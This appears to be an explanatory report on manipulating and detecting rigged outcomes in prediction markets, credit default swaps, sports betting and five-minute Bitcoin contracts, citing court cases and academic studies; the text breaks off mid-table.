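By 2026, large exchanges had the money, number of traders and record of paying winners that the earlier sites lacked. Some of their contracts depended on whether a leader survived. This Week in Gambling's *US Senate Passes DEATH BETS Act* reports that a Kalshi contract on the fate of Iran's supreme leader attracted $54 million in trading.

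That contract asked whether Ali Khamenei would leave office, and American and Israeli strikes killed him on 28 February 2026. Kalshi settled it at the last price before his death, under a clause meant to stop traders profiting from a death. If that price were $0.40, for example, a trader who had bought at $0.20 would receive $0.40 instead of $1. The clause removes most of an assassin's reward, though he could still gain if rumours of his plan raised the price first.

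The $54 million overstates what an assassin could have won, because trading totals count a contract each time it changes hands. In wartime, the people able to kill a head of state mostly work for governments. The more immediate danger is that officials will bet on an operation they know about, as Van Dyke allegedly did, or let a bet influence their advice. In February, the analytics firm Bubblemaps identified six accounts that had made $1.2 million betting on an American strike on Iran, according to CryptoPotato's *US Senate Passes DEATH BETS Act to Ban Prediction Market Contracts*. Most of the accounts had received their money within a day of the strike. That pattern suggests inside information but does not show that any bettor helped cause the strike.

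Representative Levin's office (2026) said people had bet more than half a billion dollars on the timing of American strikes on Iran. Exchanges have withdrawn some contracts themselves. The Block's *Senate passes 'Death Bets Act' to ban prediction market contracts* (2026) reported that, after criticism on social media, Polymarket took down a contract on whether a nuclear weapon would explode.

### The DEATH BETS Act

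Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, introduced a bill on 10 March 2026 to ban such contracts. In a statement from Senator Schiff's office (2026), he argued that they let insiders profit from classified information, endanger national security and encourage violence. The CFTC can already block contracts on war, terrorism and assassination, but the bill would ban them by law, so the agency could not allow them.

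The Senate passed a narrower version of the DEATH BETS Act by voice vote on 19 November. The March text, published by GovInfo, covered any contract that could be "construed as correlating closely to an individual's death". CryptoPotato reports that the version the Senate passed covers contracts that exchanges expect, when they list them, to settle mainly on a person's death. It also bans contracts that expressly refer to terrorism, assassination, war or American military operations.

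The change could matter considerably for contracts on leaders. A contract on whether a president will leave office by June does not mention assassination, and when an exchange lists it, resignation or electoral defeat may be more likely than assassination to make it pay out. The narrower text may therefore allow the contract, even though an assassin could still collect on it unless it excluded death. The bill also does not cover unregistered sites like the 2013 one, or the share options that Wenergold bought.

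The Senate's bill will expire unless the House of Representatives passes it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. When the Senate voted, a companion bill from Mike Levin, a California Democrat, had been in a House agriculture subcommittee since 3 April. The companion bill had gained its third cosponsor, the Iowa Republican Zachary Nunn, the day before the vote.

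## Credit default swaps and manufactured defaults

The Senate's bill covers bets on deaths and wars, but people can still bet on the failure of a company, usually with a credit default swap. The buyer of a swap pays a regular premium and collects if a named borrower suffers a credit event, such as bankruptcy or a missed payment. The buyer doesn't have to own any of the borrower's debt. A lender can also buy swaps on its own borrower and keep its vote on whether to rescue that borrower.

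The credit default swap market is unusually informative about outcome manipulation. The stakes are far larger than in company prediction markets, and a single dispute can involve hundreds of millions of dollars. Those trying to cause or prevent a default are mostly investment funds, whose names and plans appear in contracts and court papers. They could act fairly openly because much of what they did was lawful, or at least no court ruled otherwise. The evidence is therefore less limited to careless offenders than the match-fixing record, although it still over-represents deals that ended in a public dispute.

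### How a lender can gain from a default

After a credit event, an auction sets a price for the borrower's cheapest bond, and the sellers of protection pay the difference between that price and face value. If the price is 50 cents on the dollar, a seller of $100 million of protection pays $50 million.

Suppose a fund owns $100 million of a struggling company's bonds and also holds credit default swaps on the company. The company offers to replace the bonds with new ones worth $80 million. If the fund refuses, the company will go bankrupt and the old bonds will be worth $50 million. If the fund accepts, its swaps will pay nothing, because the standard North American contract does not count an agreed restructuring as a credit event. The swap premiums do not affect the fund's choice because it has already paid them.

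| Protection held | Fund's total if it accepts | Fund's total if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| None | $80 million | $50 million |
| $60 million | $80 million | $80 million |
| $100 million | $80 million | $100 million |
| $150 million | $80 million | $125 million |

With $150 million of protection, the fund gains $45 million by refusing the rescue. It also gains if the bankruptcy goes badly. If the bonds fetched only 30 cents on the dollar, it would have $30 million from the bonds and $105 million from its swaps, or $135 million. Legal scholars Henry Hu and Bernard Black coined the term "empty creditor" for a lender that keeps its legal rights but has no financial interest in the borrower's survival.

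### Why insured lenders can also help borrowers

*Credit Default Swaps and the Empty Creditor Problem* (Bolton and Oehmke, 2011) shows that this toughness has benefits as well as drawbacks. In the model, lenders can't verify how much cash a company has. A company that could repay may therefore claim it can't, and bargain the debt down. Lenders who expect this lend less, and some worthwhile projects go unfunded. An insured lender can reject a poor offer and collect on its swaps, so the company has less to gain by pretending. Lenders will then fund projects they would otherwise refuse.

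Suppose that a rescue would create S dollars to share, and that an uninsured lender would get a fraction q of it. A lender whose swaps would pay π in a bankruptcy receives

max(qS, π)

from the rescue, as long as π is no greater than S. If π is greater than S, the company can't match the swap payment and the rescue fails.

Suppose S has a 70% chance of being $100 million (the good case) and is otherwise $60 million (the bad case), q is one half, and the lender gets only its swap payment in a bankruptcy. An uninsured lender gets $50 million in the good case and $30 million in the bad one. With swaps that pay $60 million, it gets $60 million in both cases, and the rescue always goes ahead. With swaps that pay $100 million, it gets the full $100 million in the good case, but the company goes bankrupt in the bad one. A fair premium for those swaps is $30 million, equal to the seller's average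 payout, which leaves the lender with $70 million on average.

The lender prefers $70 million to $60 million, so it buys the larger amount of protection. This costs the company's owners $28 million on average, of which $10 million goes to the lender and $18 million is lost in unnecessary bankruptcies. Bolton and Oehmke call this over-insurance, and it occurs even when the seller has priced the swaps correctly. Over-insurance can be worse when there are several lenders, because one who buys extra protection can take money from the other lenders as well as from the company, and the other lenders share the loss if the rescue fails.

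Bolton and Oehmke oppose taking the vote away from every insured lender, because that would also remove the discipline on borrowers. They suggest disclosing swap positions or capping payouts. Speculators who own none of the debt have no vote on a rescue, so the model provides no reason to restrict them. But the model does not include a swap buyer who pays the borrower to default.

### Do swaps cause bankruptcies?

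*Does the Tail Wag the Dog?* (Subrahmanyam, Tang and Wang, 2014) found that companies became more likely to go bankrupt after credit default swaps on their debt began trading. The data cover 901 North American companies with swaps and 1,628 bankruptcies between 1997 and 2009. The estimated likelihood of bankruptcy rose from 0.14% to 0.47%, and credit ratings fell by about half a notch within two years.

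Swap trading may be linked to bankruptcy only because traders buy swaps on companies they expect to get into trouble. Subrahmanyam and colleagues therefore looked for reasons to buy protection that related to the lender and not the borrower. Banks that hedge more of their currency risk or have less capital are more likely to trade swaps on their borrowers. The link with bankruptcy remained after this adjustment, but the method would fail if banks with less capital also tended to lend to weaker companies.

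More specific evidence for empty creditors comes from the contract terms. Some swaps do not pay after a restructuring, and only these give a lender reason to prefer bankruptcy. Subrahmanyam and colleagues found a larger effect where more of a company's swaps excluded restructuring. They also found that companies borrowed more, and from more lenders, once their swaps traded, so some of the added risk may come from heavier debts and the difficulty of getting many lenders to agree.

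Direct studies of restructuring have produced conflicting results. Yadav (2014) cites András Danis's finding that when distressed companies made exchange offers, asking creditors to replace old debt with new, participation was 29% lower if swaps were traded on the company's debt. Another study found no such effect, and both used fairly small samples. A German legal reform provided a cleaner test because it removed empty creditors' influence over companies that already had swaps on their debt. *Identifying empty creditors with a shock and micro-data* (Degryse, Gündüz and colleagues, 2021) found that those companies became less likely to default after the reform.

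The problem seems to be smaller for bank loans. In *Credit Default Swaps and Lender Incentives in Bank Debt Renegotiations*, Chakraborty, Chava and Ganduri (2022) studied 2,345 companies, 278 of which had swaps traded on their debt at some point. The loans required each company to keep a financial measure, such as its net worth, above a threshold. If the company fell below it, the bank could demand repayment, which gave an empty creditor a chance to force a default. The researchers compared companies just above and just below the threshold to estimate the effect of giving the bank this right.

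Companies without swaps cut quarterly investment by 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points of capital after a breach. Companies with swaps maintained or increased theirs, and breaches were less likely to end in default after swap trading began. Banks deal repeatedly with the same borrowers and with one another, so they have reputations to protect, whereas bondholders often buy bonds from strangers. The researchers concede that they could not observe most of the banks' decisions or measure every way in which companies with swaps may differ from those without.

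Shareholders' bargaining power may also matter. Colonnello, Efing and Zucchi (2016), in *Shareholder Bargaining Power and the Emergence of Empty Creditors*, found that investors buy more protection on companies with powerful shareholders, who could otherwise get lenders to accept less. These companies are also the most exposed to the empty creditor problem.

### Paying a company to miss a payment

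A buyer of protection who can't block a rescue can offer the company money to default. The standard contract makes this cheap, because a missed payment of only $1 million is enough to trigger a payout. Kramer Levin's *Unconventional CDS Credit Events* points out that a default of that size can leave the rest of a company's debt untouched. Lenders can usually demand early repayment only after a larger default.

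In 2013, GSO Capital Partners, Blackstone's credit arm, reached such an arrangement with Codere, a Spanish gambling company. GSO helped provide a loan of about $100 million, and Codere made an interest payment a couple of days too late to avoid a credit event. GSO reportedly made about $15.6 million on its swaps. Codere was already in some distress, so it might have defaulted anyway.

The American housebuilder Hovnanian could pay its debts when GSO proposed a more elaborate deal in 2017. Hovnanian needed to refinance bonds and had struggled to find lenders. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Memorandum Opinion and Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2018) sets out the plan:

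1. GSO bought a large amount of protection on Hovnanian, along with some of its bonds and shares.
2. GSO offered Hovnanian new financing at below-market rates.
3. A Hovnanian subsidiary would buy $26 million of the company's 8% bonds.
4. Hovnanian promised not to pay that subsidiary $1.04 million of interest due on 1 May 2018. It would pay the other bondholders as usual.
5. Hovnanian would issue new bonds that paid only 5% interest and ran until 2040. These would trade well below face value, which would increase the payment on each swap.

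Solus, a hedge fund, had sold $260.5 million of protection. If the new bonds had fetched 50 cents on the dollar, Solus would have owed about $130 million because Hovnanian had skipped a payment to its own subsidiary. GSO offered Hovnanian cheap financing to give it a share of GSO's expected winnings. In the profit condition, this financing was GSO's cost of causing the event.

Solus made a rival offer of below-market financing that would have put Hovnanian in default to Solus if it missed a payment that triggered the swaps. GSO and Solus were in effect bidding for opposite outcomes, and Hovnanian chose GSO's cheaper financing.

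Solus sued for market manipulation in January 2018 and asked the court to stop the deal. Judge Laura Taylor Swain refused, because money could compensate Solus if it later won. She did not decide whether the deal was manipulation. She added that traders could change their standard contracts to prevent such defaults.

Hovnanian skipped the payment in May. But the CFTC had warned publicly that arranged defaults might count as market manipulation, and GSO and Solus settled at the end of that month. Clifford Chance's *Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Briefing* (2020) explains that the settlement released Hovnanian from its promise and that no credit event occurred. The case shows that a solvent company would agree to default in exchange for cheaper credit, but it leaves open whether a court would have found the arrangement unlawful.

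### The claim that bankrupted Windstream

Aurelius Capital Management could claim a default without the borrower's cooperation. In 2015, the American telecoms company Windstream transferred much of its network to a new company and leased it back. Schiller and Berro (2019) recount in *Court Rejects Windstream's Defenses and Awards Aurelius $310.5 Million* that Aurelius bought Windstream bonds and swaps on Windstream's debt, and in 2017 gave notice that the transfer had broken the terms of the bonds.

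Windstream issued new bonds to friendly investors, who voted to waive any breach. In December 2017, Aurelius declared its Windstream bonds immediately payable. An anonymous trader then asked the committee that rules on credit events whether Windstream had failed to pay. The committee unanimously ruled that it had not, according to Jones Day's *Windstream Credit Derivatives Determinations* (2019).

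On 15 February 2019, Judge Jesse Furman ruled for Aurelius and awarded it about $310.5 million. He found that the new bonds had not produced enough valid votes, and called Windstream's financial manoeuvres "too cute by half", as Law360 (2019) reported. The ruling let other creditors demand repayment too, and Bloomberg put Windstream's loans and bonds at about $5.8 billion. Windstream filed for bankruptcy on 25 February.

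When asked again, the committee still found no failure to pay in 2017. The bankruptcy was itself a credit event, however, so anyone who still held swaps could collect, but those whose swaps had already expired could not, even though the court had found that Windstream owed the money in 2017.

Windstream accused Aurelius of "predatory market manipulation". Aurelius had chosen to enforce a breach that other bondholders were willing to waive, but Windstream had committed the breach two years earlier, and the court upheld Aurelius's claim. Whether the swaps caused the bankruptcy depends on whether Aurelius would have sued without them. The size of its swap position would help to answer that, but it does not appear to be public.

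### Sellers who prevent a default

Sellers of protection have the opposite incentive, and can sometimes keep a borrower from defaulting by paying its debts. In 2009, Amherst Holdings, a Texas brokerage, did this with bonds backed by risky mortgages. It had sold protection on the bonds to banks including JPMorgan Chase, Royal Bank of Scotland and Bank of America. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Amherst sold about $130 million of protection, although less than $30 million of the bonds was still outstanding. The banks had paid as much as 80 to 90 cents for each dollar of protection because the mortgages looked almost certain to default.

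Amherst arranged for the company that collected the mortgage payments to buy the remaining loans and pay off the bonds in full, so the banks lost their bet even though they were right about the mortgages. If the banks had paid 80 cents on the dollar, Amherst would have received $104 million. It would have lost $26 million if the bonds had become worthless, but made at least $74 million by having them paid off.

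*Dark Knights* (Danis and Gamba, 2023) describes how GSO and another fund, Cyrus Capital Partners, sold protection on the Norwegian paper company Norske Skog and then helped to finance the company in 2016. BlueCrest, a fund that had bought protection, lost money when the company did not default.

Danis and Gamba extend Bolton and Oehmke's model by letting the seller of the swaps put money into the borrower. The lender can then insure heavily and bargain hard, and the seller will still rescue the borrower to avoid paying out. In some versions of the model, this eliminates unnecessary bankruptcies. The result is strongest with a single seller, because when many sellers share the risk, each would prefer the others to pay for the rescue.

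Interventions by buyers and sellers seem to have become more common in the late 2010s. Danis and Gamba quote the CFTC as saying in July 2019 that it had seen six similar strategies in the ten years from 2006 and 14 in the following two and a half years. Some of the increase may have come from closer attention after Hovnanian.

### The 2019 contract changes

The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the trade body that writes the standard contracts, followed the judge's suggestion. ISDA's *2019 Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Supplement* addresses arrangements in which a company triggers the swaps on its debt while suffering as little harm as possible. A missed payment now triggers the swaps only if it results from, or leads to, a decline in the borrower's creditworthiness or financial condition. Hovnanian's plan would probably have failed that test, since the company could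 afford the payment and owed it to its own subsidiary.

ISDA also dealt with bonds designed to trade cheaply. Mondaq's *Decision Time for the ISDA 2019 Narrowly Tailored Credit Events Protocol* explains that the new terms can discount a bond issued for less than 95% of its face value. A $100 bond issued for $60 might then count as only $60 of debt, so its low price would inflate the payout less.

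The changes still allow several kinds of manipulation. They apply to missed payments, not bankruptcies, so they would not have stopped the payout on Windstream. They do not prevent a lender from voting down a rescue, or a swap seller from paying off a debt. An arranged default may also pass the test if it really damages the borrower, or if the borrower is already in distress, as Codere was.

The test also requires judgement, whereas the old rule only required a large enough missed payment. The committee that applies the test consists of ten dealers and five investment firms, whose own trading may give them an interest in the result.

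A later dispute was about the wording of the contracts rather than an arranged default. In March 2023, the Swiss authorities wrote off about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds while rescuing the bank. According to the trade publication Creditflux, two hedge funds allegedly bought swaps after the write-off, hoping to profit by persuading the committee that it was a credit event. The committee ruled in May that it was not, because those bonds ranked below the debt that the swaps covered.

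## Finding fixed events in results and betting data

Most people who fix a contest try to leave no records, so researchers look for traces in data that fixers can't easily hide. They use two methods, both of which depend on knowing what honest events look like. One is to compare results with what chance would produce and look for differences that match somebody's incentives. The other is to compare movements in betting odds with what a model would predict from the score and the news.

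### Sumo wrestlers who need an eighth win

A wrestler in the upper ranks of Japanese sumo fights 15 bouts in a tournament. He rises in the rankings if he wins at least eight and falls if he wins fewer. The eighth win is worth about 11 places, compared with about 3 for any other win, and each place is worth roughly $3,000 a year. A wrestler who starts the last day with seven wins and seven losses therefore has far more to gain than an opponent who already has eight wins has to lose, so both could profit from a deal to fix the bout.

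Duggan and Levitt (2002), in *Winning Isn't Everything*, looked for such deals in more than 32,000 sumo bouts fought between 1989 and 2000. If all wrestlers were equally good and every bout was honest, 19.6% would finish with seven wins and 19.6% with eight. The actual shares were 12.2% and 26.0%. They then took the bouts in which only one wrestler was still trying to reach eight wins, and compared his success with how he and his opponent usually did.

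| Day of the tournament | Extra wins for the wrestler who needed them | Share of these bouts rigged, if rigging explains all the extra wins |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | About 5 points | 10% |
| 13 | About 11 points | 22% |
| 14 | About 15 points | 28% |
| 15 | About 25 points | 50% |

The last column is calculated from the one before it. Rigging a bout raises the intended winner's chance from 50% to 100%, so an average gain of 25 percentage points means that half the bouts were rigged.

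Extra effort by wrestlers who need a win would not explain what happened when the same two men next met. The wrestler who had won when he needed to now had a win rate about 10 percentage points lower than usual, as if he were repaying a favour, and by the meeting after that his results were back to normal. Those who had lost the crucial bout showed no such dip. The extra wins also disappeared in three tournaments held while the press was reporting allegations of rigging. Two former wrestlers publicly named 29 colleagues as corrupt and 14 as honest, and the honest group showed no detectable excess of wins in bouts they needed to win.

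In 2011, police investigating wrestlers' bets on baseball confirmed the rigging when they found text messages arranging bouts. Hori and Iwamoto extended the analysis to July 2012 in *Match-Rigging in Professional Sumo*. They found that the pattern had generally shrunk to less than half its former size after 2000 and was no longer detectable after the scandal. However, they had only eight tournaments from that last period, and they concede that wrestlers may have found subtler ways to rig bouts.

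This evidence shows that the method can work when the incentive jumps at a known point and honest effort would leave a different pattern. It doesn't measure how often bettors fix results, because the wrestlers gained rank rather than winning bets.

### College favourites that miss the spread

Wolfers (2006), in *Point Shaving*, applied the same idea to American college basketball, where a favourite's bribed players want to win by less than the point spread. If the spread is 14 points and honest margins fall evenly on either side of it, wins by 1 to 13 points should be as common as wins by 15 to 27. Among teams favoured by more than about 12 points, Wolfers found too many wins in the lower range.

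Wolfers inferred that about 6% of these strong favourites had shaved points. The reasoning is roughly that if 6% shave points, about half of them would have missed the spread anyway, so the bribes change the result against the spread in 3% of games. That moves three percentage points from the upper range to the lower, which leaves a gap of six. *Widespread corruption in sports gambling* (Borghesi, 2008) gives the sample size as 44,120 games, of which Wolfers's estimate would make about 1% corrupt, or nearly 500 between 1989 and 2005.

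Wolfers called this preliminary evidence, and said in a KSUT interview, *Economist claims to have evidence of point shaving* (2006), that his method could not identify particular teams. A larger problem was the assumption that honest margins are symmetrical. Bernhardt and Heston's *Point Shaving in College Basketball* (2010) tested this assumption on games for which bookmakers had published no spread. Hardly anyone could have bet much on these games, so there was little reason to fix them. Bernhardt and Heston used a computer ranking of the teams to estimate the missing spreads, and found much the same pattern.

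They attributed it to ordinary tactics. A team with a comfortable lead holds the ball to run down the clock, which protects the win but shrinks the margin. Gregory (2017), in *Do Basketball Scoring Patterns Reflect Illegal Point Shaving or Optimal In-Game Adjustments?*, reached the same conclusion using simulated games. He built a model of teams that care only about winning, fitted it to the first halves of 5,258 games and simulated the second halves. Although the simulations included no fixing, Wolfers's test gave a rate of "fixing" among the strongest favourites that was statistically indistinguishable from Wolfers's own.

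If honest games have the same six-point gap, the gap is not evidence that 500 games were fixed, but that doesn't show that none were. Wolfers's figures imply a sample of about 8,000 games with strong favourites, in which chance alone can move the gap by about two points either way. Even if we knew exactly how honest games turn out, the test could easily miss a true fixing rate of 1%, or 80 games.

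Other researchers have looked for additional signs of fixing, with mixed results. *Market evidence against widespread point shaving in college basketball*, by Berkowitz, Depken and Gandar (2018), uses the odds on which team will win. If these imply that the favourite has a 92% chance of winning, and it has a 50% chance of beating the spread, then bettors expect it to win by less than the spread 42% of the time. This is a better benchmark than symmetry, although the odds would already reflect any fixing that bettors knew about. Diemer and Leeds (2013), in *Failing to Cover*, see signs of fixing because results cluster on both sides of where honest games should fall. *A case study in sports law analytics*, a review of the debate, reports that Diemer and Leeds found no suspicious pattern in the national tournament, where players care more about winning and the audience is larger. According to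 the review, tactics are enough to explain most of their results.

Borghesi had found the same pattern in professional basketball and American football, and argued that players so well paid would not risk their careers for a bribe. Jontay Porter's guilty plea has since weakened that argument, though he manipulated his own statistics rather than the margin. The Philadelphia fixers mostly bribed underdogs, often for the first half only, so a test of favourites' final margins would have missed much of their fixing. Gregory found that half-time leads were nearly symmetrical, which suggests first-half results would make a cleaner test.

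### Odds that move without a reason

Companies that monitor betting look for fixes during a match. They start with a model of what the odds should be. Before the match, the model uses the teams' past results and news such as injuries. During play, it also uses the score, the time left and any players sent off.

Suppose a football match is expected to produce 2.6 goals on average. A simple model that spreads goals evenly over 90 minutes gives a 48% chance of at least three. If nobody has scored after an hour, the chance drops to about 6%, so a contract that pays $1 for at least three goals should cost about $0.06. If it costs $0.20 at several bookmakers, the monitoring system raises an alert, because somebody may be buying heavily for a reason unrelated to the score.

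An analyst looks for an innocent reason, such as a faulty score feed, a change of line-up or a popular tipster's advice. They may also check whether bettors kept buying as the price got worse, which suggests unusual confidence, and whether anything odd happened on the pitch. The company decides whether to report the match as suspicious only after this review.

In *Using Statistics to Detect Match Fixing in Sport* (2019), David Forrest and Ian McHale of the University of Liverpool evaluate the detection system run by Sportradar, a sports data company. The system compares model odds with market odds in real time, which they illustrate with examples from football and tennis. They present its alerts as a way to select matches for analysts to judge, and note that the Court of Arbitration for Sport has accepted the resulting reports as primary evidence. It is hard to measure how often such a system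 is wrong, because investigators confirm few fixes and nobody has a list of the ones it missed.

Sportradar reported 1,108 suspicious matches among the more than 850,000 it monitored in 2024, down from 1,329 the year before. The International Betting Integrity Association, a trade body for licensed bookmakers, reported 219 alerts in 2024, more than in 2023. The two counts measure different things because Sportradar relies mainly on odds from bookmakers around the world, while the association's members can see which of their own customers placed the bets, including any who opened an account that day.

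Both organisations have a commercial interest in how people read these numbers. Sportradar sells monitoring to sports bodies and data to bookmakers, so it benefits if fixing looks serious enough to need monitoring but rare enough not to put people off betting. Licensed bookmakers want governments to believe that regulated betting exposes fixers. Neither count includes fixes that left no trace in the odds, such as sumo bouts that wrestlers traded for rank, or fixes where the bets were small and the market was busy.

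### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate system produces many false alarms when fixing is rare. Suppose fixers arrange 0.5% of 100,000 matches, and a monitoring system catches 80% of the fixed matches and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 400 fixed matches and 995 honest ones.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed matches | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Honest matches | 995 | 98,505 | 99,500 |
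| All matches | 1,395 | 98,605 | 100,000 |

Only 400 of the 1,395 alerts, or about 29%, are correct. An alert still raises the chance that a match was fixed from 1 in 200 to more than 1 in 4, which is enough to justify an investigation but not a ban. If only 0.1% of matches were fixed, about 7% of the alerts would be correct.

Analysts can improve these figures greatly. If they confirm 90% of the true alerts and only 5% of the false ones, they report 360 fixed matches and about 50 that were not fixed, so 88% of their reports are correct. This assumes that the analysts and the model make different mistakes. A star player's secret injury could lead both to the wrong conclusion, because the odds would move sharply and the analyst would find no public reason for it.

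Sportradar's final count of suspicious matches must come from a much stricter process than the first alert in this example. A 1% false-alarm rate across 850,000 matches would produce about 8,500 false alerts, nearly eight times the total Sportradar reported.

### Accounts that win too often

Polymarket's public ledger lets outsiders study each account's record, though it doesn't name the owner. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) covers all 435,672 markets settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. It picks out long shots, meaning bets of at least $2,500 that one account built up within an hour at an average price of $0.35 or less. Kalshi knows its customers' names but doesn't publish which account made each trade, so only Kalshi and the authorities can run a similar check there.

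Of 66,425 long shots on Polymarket, each bought at an average price of $0.35 or less, 14% won. The share was 25% for politics and 52% for military events. The military share is high for bets at these prices, but many of the bets depended on the same few events. Before the American strike on Iran in June 2025, eight accounts placed 19 long shots on contracts for three different days. All 19 won because of that one strike, and the accounts made $1.8 million. A few such surprises could raise the share even if no trader was right about more than one event.

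Near-perfect records are also weaker evidence of inside knowledge than they seem. Accounts with such records made up 18% of those that bet on decisions by bodies such as armies and central banks, and 11% of those that bet on elections, where few people could have inside knowledge. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective acknowledges that an account has a perfect record if it has made only one bet and won it. A longer run of wins is better evidence, but an investigator has to allow for the number of accounts searched. Someone who buys at $0.20 has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of winning five independent bets in a row. If all 10,944 accounts in the sample had made five such bets, three or four would have won every time by luck.

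In the last 12 hours before military markets closed, winning long shots outnumbered losing ones in five of the six two-hour periods. This is suspicious if the event closed the market early, because the public didn't know when the event would happen. However, the 12 hours are counted back from when Polymarket settled the market, which may be some time after the event. A trader who bought after the first reports of explosions but before the price adjusted could therefore look like someone who knew about the attack in advance.

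Even a run of well-timed wins can't show why an account won. An analyst who tracks military flights, an officer who has read the orders and a commander who chose the date could all make the same purchases. So could a program that copies accounts that look well informed, which the Anti-Corruption Data Collective says some traders use. The Collective's screen estimates the risk of inside information from the kind of body that decides the event, and isn't designed to identify which winners influenced the decision.

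To show control of an event, investigators need evidence from outside the market, such as who chose the date and whether that person had any link to the account. Ledgerwood and colleagues note that a bettor can separately pay the person who controls the event, who then never appears in the trading records. They also warn against relying on complaints from people who lost, many of whom will wrongly believe the event was rigged. Contracts that repeat every few minutes, like those on Bitcoin's price, make it easier to see what normal trading looks like.

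### Statistical evidence before tribunals

Sports tribunals can act on weaker proof than criminal courts. The Court of Arbitration for Sport usually asks whether it is "comfortably satisfied" that a fix took place, a standard between the balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt. A single alert with a 29% chance of being right falls well short of that standard.

In 2016, the European football body UEFA excluded the Albanian club Skënderbeu from the Champions League for a season after its betting monitoring system flagged more than 50 of the club's matches. The Court of Arbitration for Sport upheld the decision. It treated the betting reports as valuable evidence but said that other evidence should support the figures. UEFA later banned the club from its competitions for ten years, and the court upheld that ban too.

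The case against the Ghanaian referee Joseph Lamptey rested on both betting data and a visibly wrong decision. In a World Cup qualifier in November 2016, he gave South Africa a penalty for handball although the ball had hit a Senegalese player's knee. Monitoring reports showed unusual betting on the number of goals. FIFA, football's world governing body, banned him for life. The Court of Arbitration for Sport dismissed his appeal in 2017, after finding a link between his wrong decisions and the departure from the expected odds. Either piece of evidence would have been less convincing alone, because referees make honest mistakes and odds sometimes move for no obvious reason.

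Evidence about a group is even weaker when used against one member. Hori and Iwamoto found that the sumo wrestlers punished after the 2011 scandal had, on average, been more involved in rigging than the others, but they warned that this did not justify each punishment. In 2013, a Tokyo court ruled that the sumo association had wrongly dismissed one of them, Sokokurai, and he returned to the ring.

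## A natural experiment in five-minute Bitcoin contracts

Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract settles 288 times a day, so a few weeks of data can reveal a lot, whereas the sumo researchers needed years of tournaments to find their pattern. Dai and colleagues first posted their study of the contract on 30 June 2026. By the time they revised it in November, Polymarket had changed how it settles the contract, which gave them a second experiment.

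### How buying Bitcoin can win the bet

Each contract covers a five-minute round. "Up" pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of the round is at or above its price at the start. Otherwise, "down" pays $1. Both prices come from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges into one figure. Until August 2026, Polymarket used Chainlink's figure at the exact moment the round ended.

Combining prices from many exchanges protects less than it might seem to, because traders who exploit price differences quickly bring the other exchanges into line with Binance, the largest. In a sample of about 5,500 rounds, Binance's price finished on the same side as the official result about 85% of the time, and always did so when Bitcoin had moved by more than about 0.13%. In half of all rounds Bitcoin moves by less than 0.07%, so a small push to the price can decide the result.

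Suppose Bitcoin is slightly below its starting price ten seconds before the round ends, and a trader holds 10,000 "up" contracts that she bought at $0.08 each. She buys $1.7 million of Bitcoin to push the price up, then sells it after the round. If she loses 0.05% on the two Bitcoin trades, including fees, the push costs her $850. If it works 34% of the time, her contracts return $3,400 on average. After subtracting the $850 and the $800 she paid for the contracts, her expected profit is $1,750. The size of the Bitcoin purchase and the success rate are averages from the study, and the other figures are invented.

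Finance scholars call this cash-settlement manipulation, because the contract pays cash based on the asset's price and nobody has to deliver the asset itself. Praveen Kumar and Duane Seppi modelled it for futures in 1992, and later researchers found distorted prices when share options and volatility contracts expired. Those researchers could not follow individual accounts, which is possible with Polymarket's ledger.

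### What changed after the launch

Trading in the five-minute contract began on 12 February 2026. Dai and colleagues compared Binance trading over the next 56 days with trading over 100 days in 2025, before Polymarket listed any contracts of this family. They measured net order flow, the gap between purchases and sales by traders who accept prices already on offer. They compared the last ten seconds of each five-minute period with the earlier part of the same period to allow for general changes in Bitcoin trading.

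After the launch, net order flow in the last ten seconds rose by about 50%, and the size of the price move in those seconds grew by about 15%. About a tenth of that move then reversed within ten seconds, which had not happened in 2025. A price move caused by buying that carries no news tends to fade, unlike one caused by news.

Something else about Bitcoin trading could have changed that winter, so a comparison of rounds within the same weeks is more convincing. In about 6% of rounds, "up" still cost between $0.40 and $0.60 ten seconds before the end. The jump in order flow was 3.9 times as large in those rounds as in the others, and about a quarter of the last price move reversed. People trading Bitcoin for unrelated reasons would not care how close a Polymarket bet was. But the reversal was only partial, so some of the late trading probably reflected news.

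Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, launched in October 2025 with the same settlement rule, had a much smaller effect. Before February, its settlements raised late order flow by about 7%, with no measurable effect on the price and no reversal. Dai and colleagues attribute the difference to the longer horizon, which gives Bitcoin more time to move away from its starting price, so a small push to the price can change fewer results.

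The paper's appendix gives a reason to doubt this explanation. After February, both contracts settled together 132 times with only the fifteen-minute one near even odds. The late jump in order flow was about three times as large at those times as when neither contract was near even, and more of the price move reversed. Traders seem to have been manipulating the fifteen-minute contract as well, perhaps after learning the tactic on the shorter one. The quiet first months may therefore make a longer horizon look more protective than it is.

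### Near-certain bets that lost

To find the rounds most likely to contain a push, Dai and colleagues divided the net order flow in the last ten seconds by the typical flow earlier in the same round. They classed the top tenth as manipulated, which was 1,613 of 16,073 rounds, each with late flow at least 16 times the typical figure. The measure uses only Binance trades, so it does not depend on the contract's price or result. The one-tenth cut-off is a convention and does not estimate how many rounds traders really manipulated. The flagged rounds fell disproportionately at weekends and at night in Europe and America, when it takes less money to move Bitcoin's price.

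The table shows how often the less favoured side won.

| Price of the favoured side ten seconds before the end | Underdog's wins when flagged trading pushed its way | Underdog's wins in normal rounds |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 to $0.60 | 65% | 41% |
| $0.60 to $0.70 | 68% | 29% |
| $0.70 to $0.80 | 54% | 18% |
| $0.80 to $0.90 | 54% | 9% |
| $0.90 to $1.00 | 34% | 1% |

The last row covers 304 flagged rounds, about 104 of which ended in an upset. These results show that late trading could overturn a bet that traders had priced as nearly settled, but not why people traded, because a rush of buying after real news would also have helped the underdog.

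### Who gained and who lost

Dai and colleagues labelled an account a manipulator if it traded in at least five flagged rounds and made at least $2,000 in them. Market makers are accounts that mostly wait for others to accept their offers and finish each round with nearly balanced holdings. The researchers classed all other accounts as retail. The figures below are before fees.

| Type of account | Number | Profit in flagged rounds | Profit in normal rounds |
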